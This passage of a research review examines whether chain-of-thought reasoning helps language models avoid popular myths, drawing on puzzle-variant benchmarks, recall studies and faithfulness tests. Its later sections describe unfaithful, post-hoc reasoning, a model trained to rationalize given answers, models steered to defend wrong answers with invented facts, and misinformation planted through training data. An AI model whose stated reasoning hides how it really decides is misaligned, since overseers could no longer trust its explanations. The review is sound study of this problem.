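| Circular dependency | Needing the thing one is trying to get | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| Negation | Losing track of nested negatives | −13.3 | 0.0 |
| Naive physics | Repeating folk beliefs about physics | −26.7 | 0.0 |

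The naive physics category is the closest to misconception questions. Tang defines its trap as reproducing folk-physics misconceptions from training data, which nearly matches the definition of an imitative falsehood. Thinking also hurt GPT-5.4's performance most in this category. Tang attributes this to the model sometimes starting with the right answer and then reasoning its way to a wrong one.

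The samples are too small to support much of an explanation. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its total of 300 responses per model implies three. Each category score then rests on 15 responses, and a 26.7-point change is four responses. One question answered wrongly in all three runs, plus one wrong answer elsewhere, would account for the whole drop. Claude Opus 4.6 got about 14 of its 15 physics responses right in both modes, so thinking could hardly have improved its score there.

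The other category close to misconceptions, embedded false premises, is even less informative. Claude answered all of its questions correctly with and without thinking, and the table of changes omits the category. BrainBench therefore provides no evidence that thinking helps with misconceptions, and only weak evidence that it hurts.

### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark from Google, gives a clearer picture of what reasoning contributes. It contains 136 original questions that people find easy and three close variants of each, for a total of 544. At least three out of four people solved each original with only pen and paper, but at least one of five AI models got each original wrong when the researchers were choosing questions. The questions are therefore harder for models than a random sample of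 easy questions would be.

The best five of 18 models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right on four tries each, or 16 answers in a row. The best five averaged 86%. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all 16 right only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. The errors therefore cluster on particular questions, and asking again will often produce the same mistake.

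More reasoning made models more consistent, mainly on text. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, cutting reasoning from high to low reduced the 16-in-a-row score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 97.5% to 55.1%. On visual tasks, such as counting objects in a picture, the score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A model can use a chain of thought to keep track of letters or sums, but can't easily use one to recover a detail it misperceived in an image. Visual errors made up 73% of all wrong answers.

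The models also differed in how much reasoning they needed. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no thinking and 44.7% with a lot of thinking, but a low setting was enough for 78% of that gain. Gemini 4 Neon did as well on its low setting as on its highest.

These results agree with Sprague and colleagues' earlier finding that chains of thought help most when there are intermediate results to track. They provide less evidence about traps. An AI model classified about 8% of the wrong answers as cases where the model being tested had solved a familiar puzzle instead of the one it was given, or had accepted a false premise.

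### Altered versions of famous puzzles

A well-known riddle describes a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, which removes the trick because Monday is three days after Friday. They also removed the trick from 29 other riddles, and gave both versions of each riddle to nine models and 100 people.

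The models were right on 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People were right on 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong. All nine models ran with thinking off, so extended reasoning did not cause these errors.

It is less clear whether reasoning would have prevented these errors. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made trivial versions of 97 famous puzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the solver has to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't. The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and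 they all turn maroon.

Every model did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, and the ordinary model GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. When the researchers kept the logic but changed the setting, for example by replacing chameleons with football fans, every model improved. The models could do the reasoning, but the familiar wording interfered.

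Malek and colleagues were encouraged that reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on the trivial versions, but most of their comparisons are between models that also differ in other ways. Gemini 2.0 Flash and its thinking version are a closer match, and there the ordinary version did better, scoring 53% on the 64 trivial puzzles with simple answers, compared with 36% for the thinking version.

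In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more pairs of this kind. They wrote 80 simplified puzzles based on ten famous ones and ran each puzzle 16 times. Each pair below is either one model in two modes or an ordinary model and its reasoning counterpart. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Pair | Ordinary | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 67.7 | 37.2 |
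| Qwen3-235B, thinking off and on | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2 | 38.4 |

In three of the six pairs, the model scored at least 20 points lower with long reasoning than with short reasoning. All the models were prompted to reason step by step, so the pairs don't show how direct answers would have scored, which might have been higher or lower than either. Still, these are large drops within the same model.

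#### How a famous puzzle takes over

One of the simplified puzzles describes a pair of rabbits as permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A model gave that answer with thinking off. With thinking on, it dismissed the literal reading as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and worked through the Fibonacci sequence, which solves the famous version. Another question included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but o3 treated the statement as a typo.

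Jang and colleagues distinguish three patterns. A model may multiply interpretations until it abandons the plain one, assume that the user made a mistake, or follow only part of the instructions. A model can do any of these without misreading the question. Qwen3-32B's reasoning took account of the altered conditions 96% of the time with thinking on and 84% with it off, yet its answers were much worse with thinking on, because the reasoning went on to depart from those conditions.

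This habit is hard to remove without hurting performance on ordinary problems. A tight limit on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score from 29.6% to 51.5% on competition problems with an unusual added condition, but cut it from 72.8% to 28.7% on the original problems.

Training text makes both the gum myth and the stock solution to a famous puzzle likely answers. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports the same error on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, where models often reproduced stock solutions that no longer fitted. Unlike a question about the gum myth, an altered puzzle contains the information that rules out the stock answer. If a model's reasoning can lead it to dismiss a condition stated in the question, a myth that nothing in the question contradicts should be at least as hard to correct.

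### Distractors and longer reasoning

Irrelevant material can also mislead a model that reasons for longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In the simplest task, the model is told that you have an apple and an orange, reads some sentences about probabilities, and has to say how many fruits you have, which is always two.

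Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to about 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. It tried to use every number in the prompt, and in some chains of thought it considered the simple answer before returning to the distractors. DeepSeek-R1 showed a larger drop across five answers to each question, which the researchers ranked by length. With five distractors, about 70% of its shortest answers were right, compared with about 30% of its longest.

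That comparison does not show that length caused the errors, because a model may write more once its reasoning has gone wrong. When Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1 showed no such decline, but Claude still did.

They also disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. One question described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox and began calculating. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy on these questions, most clearly for o3, probably because the distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

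Another task comes closer to misconceptions, because the model had to use its general knowledge to predict students' grades from details such as study time, sleep and stress level. Study time predicted grades best. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study time, but with more reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades less well. Giving the model examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this. Several other models showed no clear trend.

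Longer reasoning does not always make models less accurate. The same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic however long they reasoned. Their accuracy also fell little on older tasks that researchers had collected because larger models did worse on them. TruthfulQA scores once fell with model size too, so this small decline is a modest reason to doubt that longer reasoning makes models repeat more myths. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), longer answers were more accurate on two of four benchmarks and less accurate on the other two. When the researchers added misleading text, longer answers were less accurate on all four.

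Some reports of overthinking partly reflect how the models were scored. *DNR Bench* (Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2025) contains 150 easy but deceptive prompts, many with no valid answer. With a limit of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-4o beat the reasoning models in almost every category, and DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero. When the researchers removed the limit and told the models they could decline to answer, R1 and o3-mini did better on average than GPT-4o, which shows that they could recognise questions with no answer but had been slow to stop.

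### When the missing piece is a fact

Success on trick questions would carry over to misconceptions if a model could recall a needed fact as easily as it can reread a condition in the question. Hagendorff and colleagues came close to testing this with 50 questions that each contain a disguised error. They asked, for example, which artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid. The tempting reply is Antoni Gaudí, but the church is in Barcelona. Whenever a model replied Gaudí, they asked it separately where the church is, and counted the reply as falling for the trap only if it answered correctly.

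GPT-3 was misled by the trick questions 72% of the time, so it often failed to use a fact it had. Adding an instruction to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions reduced this to 28%. But that instruction specified what to look for, and people who ask about gum don't usually warn the model that the popular answer is false.

A proper test would combine this knowledge check with a comparison of prompts. For the gum question, the researcher would first ask the model, in a separate prompt, whether the gut moves along objects it can't digest. The model would then answer the gum question with and without reasoning, and with and without that fact in the prompt. If reasoning helped even when the model had to recall the fact, the skill that works on trick questions would carry over, at least for facts the model has learned. It would not carry over if reasoning helped only when the prompt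 supplied the fact.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, ran a similar test on 6,828 multiple-choice questions from school lessons, mostly in science and language. With no added information, thinking changed 10.9% of the small model Qwen3-8B's answers from wrong to right and 1.1% from right to wrong, a net gain of 9.9 points. Adding a helpful fact to the prompt reduced the gain to between 6.8 and 8.4 points. Thinking therefore helped even when the model had to rely on its own knowledge.

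Misleading statements in the prompt nearly erased that benefit. With two such statements, Qwen3-8B scored 74.9% without thinking and 77.0% with it. Hunyuan-7B, a second small model, scored 63.6% without thinking and 62.5% with it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that thinking amplifies the damage from misinformation, but the scores with thinking fell more mainly because they started higher. A myth that the model itself recalls may have a similar effect to a misleading statement in the prompt. If so, reasoning would help least on the questions where the model is most likely to recall the myth.

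## How reasoning helps a model recall a fact it already holds

Models answer many one-step factual questions correctly only when they reason first, even though a question like "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" leaves nothing to deduce. Two studies from Google Research explain much of this effect. They bear on misconceptions because a model that repeats the gum myth may have stored the correction but failed to recall it.

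### Answers that appear only with reasoning

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. They used 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" The models could not search the web.

One attempt per question can't show whether a model is unable to produce the right answer or merely unlikely to. The researchers therefore sampled 100 answers to each question with thinking on and 100 with it off, then calculated pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is right. If a model gives the right answer in 1% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Pass@*k* stayed higher with thinking on for every model on both datasets, and the gap often widened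 as *k* grew. The gap would have closed if reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@*k*.

About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact. The questions that the dataset labels as multi-step or as requiring reasoning gained no more than the rest, although there were too few to rule out a difference. So the gain seems to come mostly from better recall.

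### Extra computation, whatever the text

One possible explanation is that a long chain of thought gives the model more computation before it answers, even if the text is useless. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the results of earlier ones.

To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The model might perform better in thinking mode because its training favoured that mode, so they also ran a version with the sentence written only once. Repeating the sentence worked better than writing it once, so length itself accounts for part of the gain.

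In one example, the model had to give the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. In its chain of thought, the model only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. The model also answered 2018 after long filler, but not after the single sentence.

On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank. Filler never matched real reasoning on pass@*k* overall, but it came close on a single try, where real reasoning scored about 28% and 57% on nearly the same questions. For a user who asks once, extra computation may account for most of the benefit of reasoning.

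*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler helped some recent open models, whereas older experiments had found no gain. The gain was on calculations, not recall. With its reasoning suppressed, Kimi K2.5 solved 28.7% of the systems of equations it was given, and 45.8% when it first wrote 25 counting tokens. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on one task and not at all on addition.

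### Related facts that lead to the right one

The chains of thought in *Thinking to Recall* listed candidate answers, search plans and facts on the same topic, and rarely contained deductions. Gekhman and colleagues propose that writing down related facts makes the right one easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash incorrectly named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right answer, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev.

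Listing kings also produces more tokens, which give the model more computation, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the facts from that of the computation. They had a model extract the facts from each chain of thought and delete any that restated the question or revealed the answer. In the Nepal example, that removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. They gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off, and it named Birendra. When they gave it filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

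On both datasets, the facts helped much more than equally long filler and recovered most of the pass@*k* gain from reasoning. On EntityQuestions, replacing the chain of thought with a short list of facts worked as well as the full chain. Some lists still mentioned the right answer as one candidate among several, which could have inflated the result. When the researchers deleted every fact that mentioned the right answer, the lists helped less, but still much more than filler.

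#### When the related facts are false

The model produces these facts itself, and some of them are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 chains of thought per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains with only true facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

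Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains of thought on the same question. They plotted the success rate of chains with a false fact against that of chains without one. A slope of 1 would mean no difference, and the fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. Much of the raw gap therefore seems to come from question difficulty. Random noise in the success rates also tends to flatten a fitted line, so the remaining effect may be smaller than it appears. Inserting a false fact into an otherwise unchanged chain would test more directly whether such facts cause wrong answers.

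Keeping only chains of thought whose facts all passed the check would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The same filter could discard a chain containing the claim that swallowed gum stays in the stomach for seven years, but a checker with web access could also look up the answer directly.

### Facts not stored and facts not recalled

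Priming can only help if the model has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't recall. The study uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, one of which is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

To test whether a model had stored this fact, they showed it the Wikipedia passage up to where Paterson's name appears. In one task the model continued the passage, and in the other it answered a question about the missing name. It attempted each task eight times with thinking off, so that it couldn't easily work out the answer. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable attempts at either task were right.

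The recall test left out the passage. Two questions asked for the bassist and two, in reverse, asked for the band. To pass, the model had to be right more than half the time on all four. If it passed the storage test and failed this one, it had stored the fact but couldn't recall it.

By this measure, GPT-5 had stored about 95% of the facts. It recalled 61.6% of all the facts directly and a further 21.5% only with thinking. Another 12.2% were stored, but it couldn't recall them in either mode. Thinking thus recovered about 64% of the stored facts that GPT-5 couldn't recall directly (21.5 of 33.7 percentage points). Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of such facts, but only 5–15% of the facts the models hadn't stored (the paper also gives the upper figure as 20%). Successes on facts that weren't stored may be guesses, deductions from other facts, or stored facts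 that the test failed to detect.

When they reasoned, the models trained to think gave the right answer in nearly all of their attempts on more questions. This suggests that thinking did more than make their answers varied enough for one to be right. Gemma 3, which reasoned only because the prompt told it to, was right at least once on more questions but right every time on fewer. This drop in consistency may be one reason step-by-step prompting did so little for ordinary models on TruthfulQA. Calderon and colleagues caution that the model families also differ in other ways.

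#### Larger gains where recall is weakest

Thinking helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. The researchers called a fact rare if its Wikipedia page was in the bottom fifth by views, and popular if it was in the top fifth. The table covers only facts that the model had stored.

| Model and type of fact or question | Recalled directly | Gain with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular facts | 84.6% | +11.3 points |
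| Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts | 63.3% | +20.1 points |
| GPT-5, questions in the original direction | 82.9% | +12 points |
| GPT-5, reversed questions | 74.0% | +19 points |

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, so most of its trouble with rare facts was recalling them. Reversed questions were no harder than the others in multiple-choice form, where the model only had to recognise the answer. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall gets harder the more a question differs from the training text that contained the fact.

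A different kind of hint tends to help a model recall the same facts that reasoning does. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested this by giving Llama 3.1 8B the first token of the right answer to questions it had got wrong. The hint fixed 59.9% of the errors that reasoning also fixed in at least one of 16 attempts, but only 26.6% of the others. We would expect this difference if the model had stored the facts that reasoning helped it recall, although a first token also makes guessing easier.

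When a model is small and the facts are obscure, there is often little for reasoning to recover. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports that thinking raised the share of facts that Gemma-4-12B knew in English from 10.0% to 11.7%, but about three quarters remained unknown. The model wrote roughly twice as much reasoning about facts it didn't know as about those it did.

### Training a model to recall

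Reasoning training concentrates on mathematics and code, so models may not learn to reason in ways that help them recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. It answered 45.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly with an empty chain of thought and 60.1% with its usual reasoning. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy by another 1.1 points but did not help on mathematics problems.

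They then trained the model on TriviaQA by reinforcement learning. An exact match with the known answer earned a reward of 1, and a longer response that contained the answer earned 0.5. They did not reward the reasoning itself. The model's score rose to 70.0% on TriviaQA, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. On the much harder SimpleQA, it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance.

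The chains of thought grew only slightly, from an average of 94 to 107 tokens on TriviaQA, and did not look better reasoned. Often the right answer appeared sooner. When asked who Canada's first woman prime minister was, the untrained model rejected the question as false on the mistaken grounds that Canada had never had one. The trained model named Kim Campbell almost immediately. A model that readily rejects claims as false will reject some true ones, which is a risk for any attempt to train models against misconceptions.

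### From rare facts to popular falsehoods

Gekhman et al. and Calderon et al. asked about facts that are rare or hard to recall for other reasons, not about popular falsehoods. For their results to apply to the gum question, the model must have stored the correction but give the myth when it answers directly. Its reasoning must then bring up facts tied to the correction rather than to the myth, and its final answer must follow those facts.

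#### Has the model stored the correction?

Large recent models have probably learned the correct answers to most common-misconception questions. They store nearly all popular Wikipedia facts, and *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) points out that web text is likely to contain refutations of myths as well as the myths.

A model can therefore also store both the correct account and the misconception. It might continue the opening of an encyclopedia article on chewing gum correctly, but continue the opening of a playground story with the claim that swallowed gum stays in the stomach for seven years. The storage test of Calderon and colleagues would reveal this only if it used both kinds of passage.

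Models may store some myths as fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on documents containing false claims. With enough of these documents, the models chose the planted answer 95.8–100% of the time when asked directly. Myths about specialised subjects are likely candidates. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), GPT-4 was the best of the models tested on 28 statements about autism, but its error rate was 41.6%, higher than the average for people. Error rates alone can't show whether GPT-4 lacked the corrections or failed to recall them.

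#### Does the myth win in the direct answer?

GPT-3 often gave a wrong answer even though it held the right one, and the strongest current models do this less often. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) describe models that give such wrong answers with high certainty. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) suggests a possible mechanism, in which a common association suppresses a rarer one that shares much of its wording.

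A dominant myth is harder to displace than the wrong answers in the recall studies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the right king and nine other names a probability of 10% each. If related facts make the right name five times as likely relative to the others, it rises to 36% and each of the others falls to 7%, so the model now picks the right king. On the gum question, suppose the correction also starts at 10% but the myth starts at 80%. The same boost raises the correction to 36%, but the myth only falls to 57%, so the model still picks the myth.

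#### Does reasoning bring up the right facts?

The recall studies provide little support for expecting reasoning to help on misconception questions. Priming works through facts on the same topic. A list of Nepal's kings points to only one answer for the tenth king, but facts about chewing gum, such as its indigestibility, can lead to either the myth or the correction. Extra computation doesn't inherently make the correct answer more likely either, and might just as well strengthen the myth.

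Many of the corrections in a model's training data appear in articles that debunk myths, but users ask about gum without mentioning myths. If recall depends on resemblance to the original text, as Calderon and colleagues conclude, then a chain of thought that includes the words "this is a common myth" could help the model recall the correction. In their study, thinking helped models recall rare and reversed facts in a similar situation.

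*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) comes closer to testing rival accounts, with 1,094 questions about little-known facts on which documented sources differ. Reasoning helped some leading models recall all the accounts. But in two examples, it led a model to treat one account as the consensus and drop the other, which it had included when answering without reasoning. A model could easily mistake a popular myth for the consensus in the same way.

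#### Does the answer follow the facts?

When a model recalls rare facts, the content of its reasoning affects its answer, at least in Gemini 2.5 Flash, where supplying the facts extracted from the reasoning changed the answers. *Bypassing the Rationale* found that the chain of thought had almost no causal influence on answers to TruthfulQA questions, which test common myths, but had more influence on multi-step arithmetic. The difference between the TruthfulQA result and the recall studies could come from a strong initial preference for the myth, the choice of models, or the method of measurement.

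### When reasoning gains, does nothing or loses

The outcome for a set of misconception questions depends on how many corrections the model has stored, how many of those it already gives without reasoning, and what its reasoning tends to recall. The table shows three invented cases with 100 questions each. In the first, reasoning recovers half of the stored corrections that the direct answer misses, which is about the middle of the range that Calderon and colleagues found for ordinary facts. It also recovers the correct answer to a tenth of the questions where the model has stored the myth as fact.

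| | Reasoning recalls the correction | Little left to recover | Reasoning recalls the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction stored, direct answer right | 60 | 93 | 60 |
| Correction stored, direct answer wrong | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Myth stored as fact, direct answer wrong | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrected, where the correction is stored | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Corrected, where the myth is stored as fact | 2 | 0 | 0 |
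| Spoiled | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| **Score with direct answers** | **60** | **93** | **60** |
| **Score with reasoning** | **69** | **93** | **55** |

The first and third models have stored the same facts, but reasoning raises one's score by nine points and lowers the other's by five. Where a model has stored the myth as fact, reasoning has almost no effect in any of the three cases, because the model has no correct answer to recover or lose.

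As models improve, reasoning has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil. It corrects 12 of the first model's answers, so it would do net harm only if it spoiled more than 12 of the 60 that were already right, or one in five. It corrects only one of the second model's answers, so spoiling two of the 93 that were already right would do net harm. Losses on that scale are plausible, since Calderon and colleagues found that models lost some facts with thinking turned on, and the same happens with some trivia questions.

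## When the reasoning defends an answer already chosen

Suppose a model writes that the body cannot digest chewing gum, then concludes that swallowed gum stays in the stomach for seven years. Three different things could have happened, though many people would call this rationalization.

The reasoning may be post-hoc, meaning that it had no effect because the model would have given the myth anyway. It may be rationalization in the strict sense, meaning that the model already leaned towards the myth and then argued for it, perhaps becoming more certain as it did. Or the model may have been about to answer correctly until the sentence about digestion led it to the myth. In that case the reasoning caused the error, so "misleading reasoning" is a better name.

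The written text can look the same in all three cases. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to reason post hoc. Its prompts stated the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it, but the reasoning in its training examples was the same text that an ordinary comparison model learned from.

To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to ask the question many times and change the reasoning. The table shows how often a hypothetical model might answer with the gum myth under three conditions. In the third, the researcher deletes the sentence about digestion and lets the model continue from there.

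| | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Rationalization | 60% | 90% | 85%, with a new argument for the myth |
| Misleading reasoning | 10% | 90% | 15% |

Real cases will overlap. A model that starts at 90% and argues for the myth at length is rationalizing, but its reasoning is also post hoc. The distinction still matters in practice because, with these invented figures, turning reasoning off removes most of the misled model's errors, a third of the rationalizing model's, and none of the post-hoc model's.

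### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised four tests of faithfulness, meaning how far the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. They ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions, including TruthfulQA. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each.

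In the truncation test, the model had to answer with each chain cut off before the first sentence, and again after every sentence. If its answer after one sentence matches its answer after the full chain, the remaining sentences did not change it.

In the inserted-mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The inserted error changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, found that 6% was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

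Both tests produce an area score. For truncation, a curve shows how often the model's answer matches the one it gives after the full chain, as the share of the reasoning it has seen rises from 0 to 1. The score is the area above the curve, averaged over chains of different lengths, with common lengths counting for more. For the other test, the curve is plotted against how much of the reasoning came before the mistake.

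If 78% of answers match the final answer with no reasoning, and the figure rises steadily to 100%, the area above the line is a triangle of ½ × 0.22 × 1 = 0.11, which is the score for TruthfulQA. This means that stopping the reasoning at a random point would change the final answer about 11% of the time. On the algebra problems, it would do so 44% of the time.

| Question set | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning |
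|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

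The model therefore relied on its reasoning much less for misconceptions than for algebra. But quite different patterns can produce a score of 0.11. The score would also be 0.11 if reasoning changed 44% of the answers, with all the changes spread evenly over the first half of the chain (½ × 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.11).

The score also does not show whether the changes make answers right or wrong. In the example where 22% of answers change, accuracy on TruthfulQA rises by only about 4 points. If every change were from wrong to right or from right to wrong, reasoning would correct about 13% of the answers and make about 9% wrong. There could therefore be a good deal of misleading reasoning even when the score is low.

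The score also does not isolate rationalization, because it includes the 59% of TruthfulQA questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and reasoning that leaves a correct answer unchanged does no harm. A study of how models defend myths would need to calculate the score only for questions where the direct answer was the myth.

The inserted-mistake scores also call for caution. The model may correct the error and keep its answer, even though it took the reasoning into account. It also generates the rest of the chain anew, so some answers will change by chance.

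Reasoning can also influence answers without improving them. LogiQA has the second-highest scores in the table, but reasoning raised accuracy on it by only 1 point. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy by nearly 5 points.

In the other two tests, Lanham and colleagues looked for explanations other than the meaning of the text. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to see whether the extra computation alone was enough. Accuracy did not rise on any set, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA. Gekhman and colleagues later found that filler helped Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts, so this result may not hold for newer models.

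To test whether the model's wording encoded hidden information that helped it answer, researchers had another model paraphrase the beginning of each chain without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly every set, so whatever the model gained from its reasoning did not depend on the exact wording.

#### An unchanged answer may just be a known one

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes give the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often than the 13-billion-parameter model. They concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

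Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with older open models and found a problem with the measure. The smallest model, from the Pythia family, chose the same letter almost every time, so it kept the same answer on 99.2% of TruthfulQA questions but was right on only about 26%.

After Bentham and colleagues corrected for models' preferences for certain answer letters, the share of answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning closely tracked accuracy, with an R² of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). A model that knows the answer will usually give it either way. The researchers reject the idea that this makes the model's reasoning unfaithful, and they advise against using the share of unchanged answers to measure unfaithfulness.

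Their TruthfulQA results also show that reasoning can have a large effect on misconception questions. These are the figures for Llama 2, with the answer options shuffled:

| Llama 2 model | Answers changed by reasoning | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 46% | 28.2% | 43.2% |
| 13 billion parameters | 49% | 31.1% | 47.9% |
| 70 billion parameters | 40% | 46.4% | 56.0% |

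Some of these answers would have changed on a second run anyway, but chance alone would not raise accuracy by 10 to 17 points. The models were weak by current standards, so they had many errors to correct. They may also have used the reasoning to spot clues in the answer options. Still, the gains are hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning about misconceptions always defends an answer already chosen.

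### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

Another approach is to look inside the model before it writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five small ordinary models and four kinds of two-option question, including whether a statement about history contained an anachronism and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

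The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged these separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the position of a new question's activations along that direction predicts the eventual answer.

The prediction was almost perfect for anachronisms, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 depending on the model. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.96 for sport and lowest for logic puzzles, at 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning also tended to help most on logic puzzles. The models seem to have chosen many of the factual answers before they started writing, but worked out more of the logical ones as they wrote.

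Cox and colleagues then took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its activations towards the wrong answer while it reasoned. The model defended the wrong answer in two main ways. Sometimes it invented a fact. One model, pushed to accept an implausible sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi, wrote that he was a basketball player. At other times it stated only true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. An argument that gum stays in the stomach for seven years because the body cannot digest it has the same flaw.

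The pushing continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly, without affecting any answer the model had reached beforehand. In the one reasoning model tested, the answer was somewhat predictable, but pushing rarely changed it.

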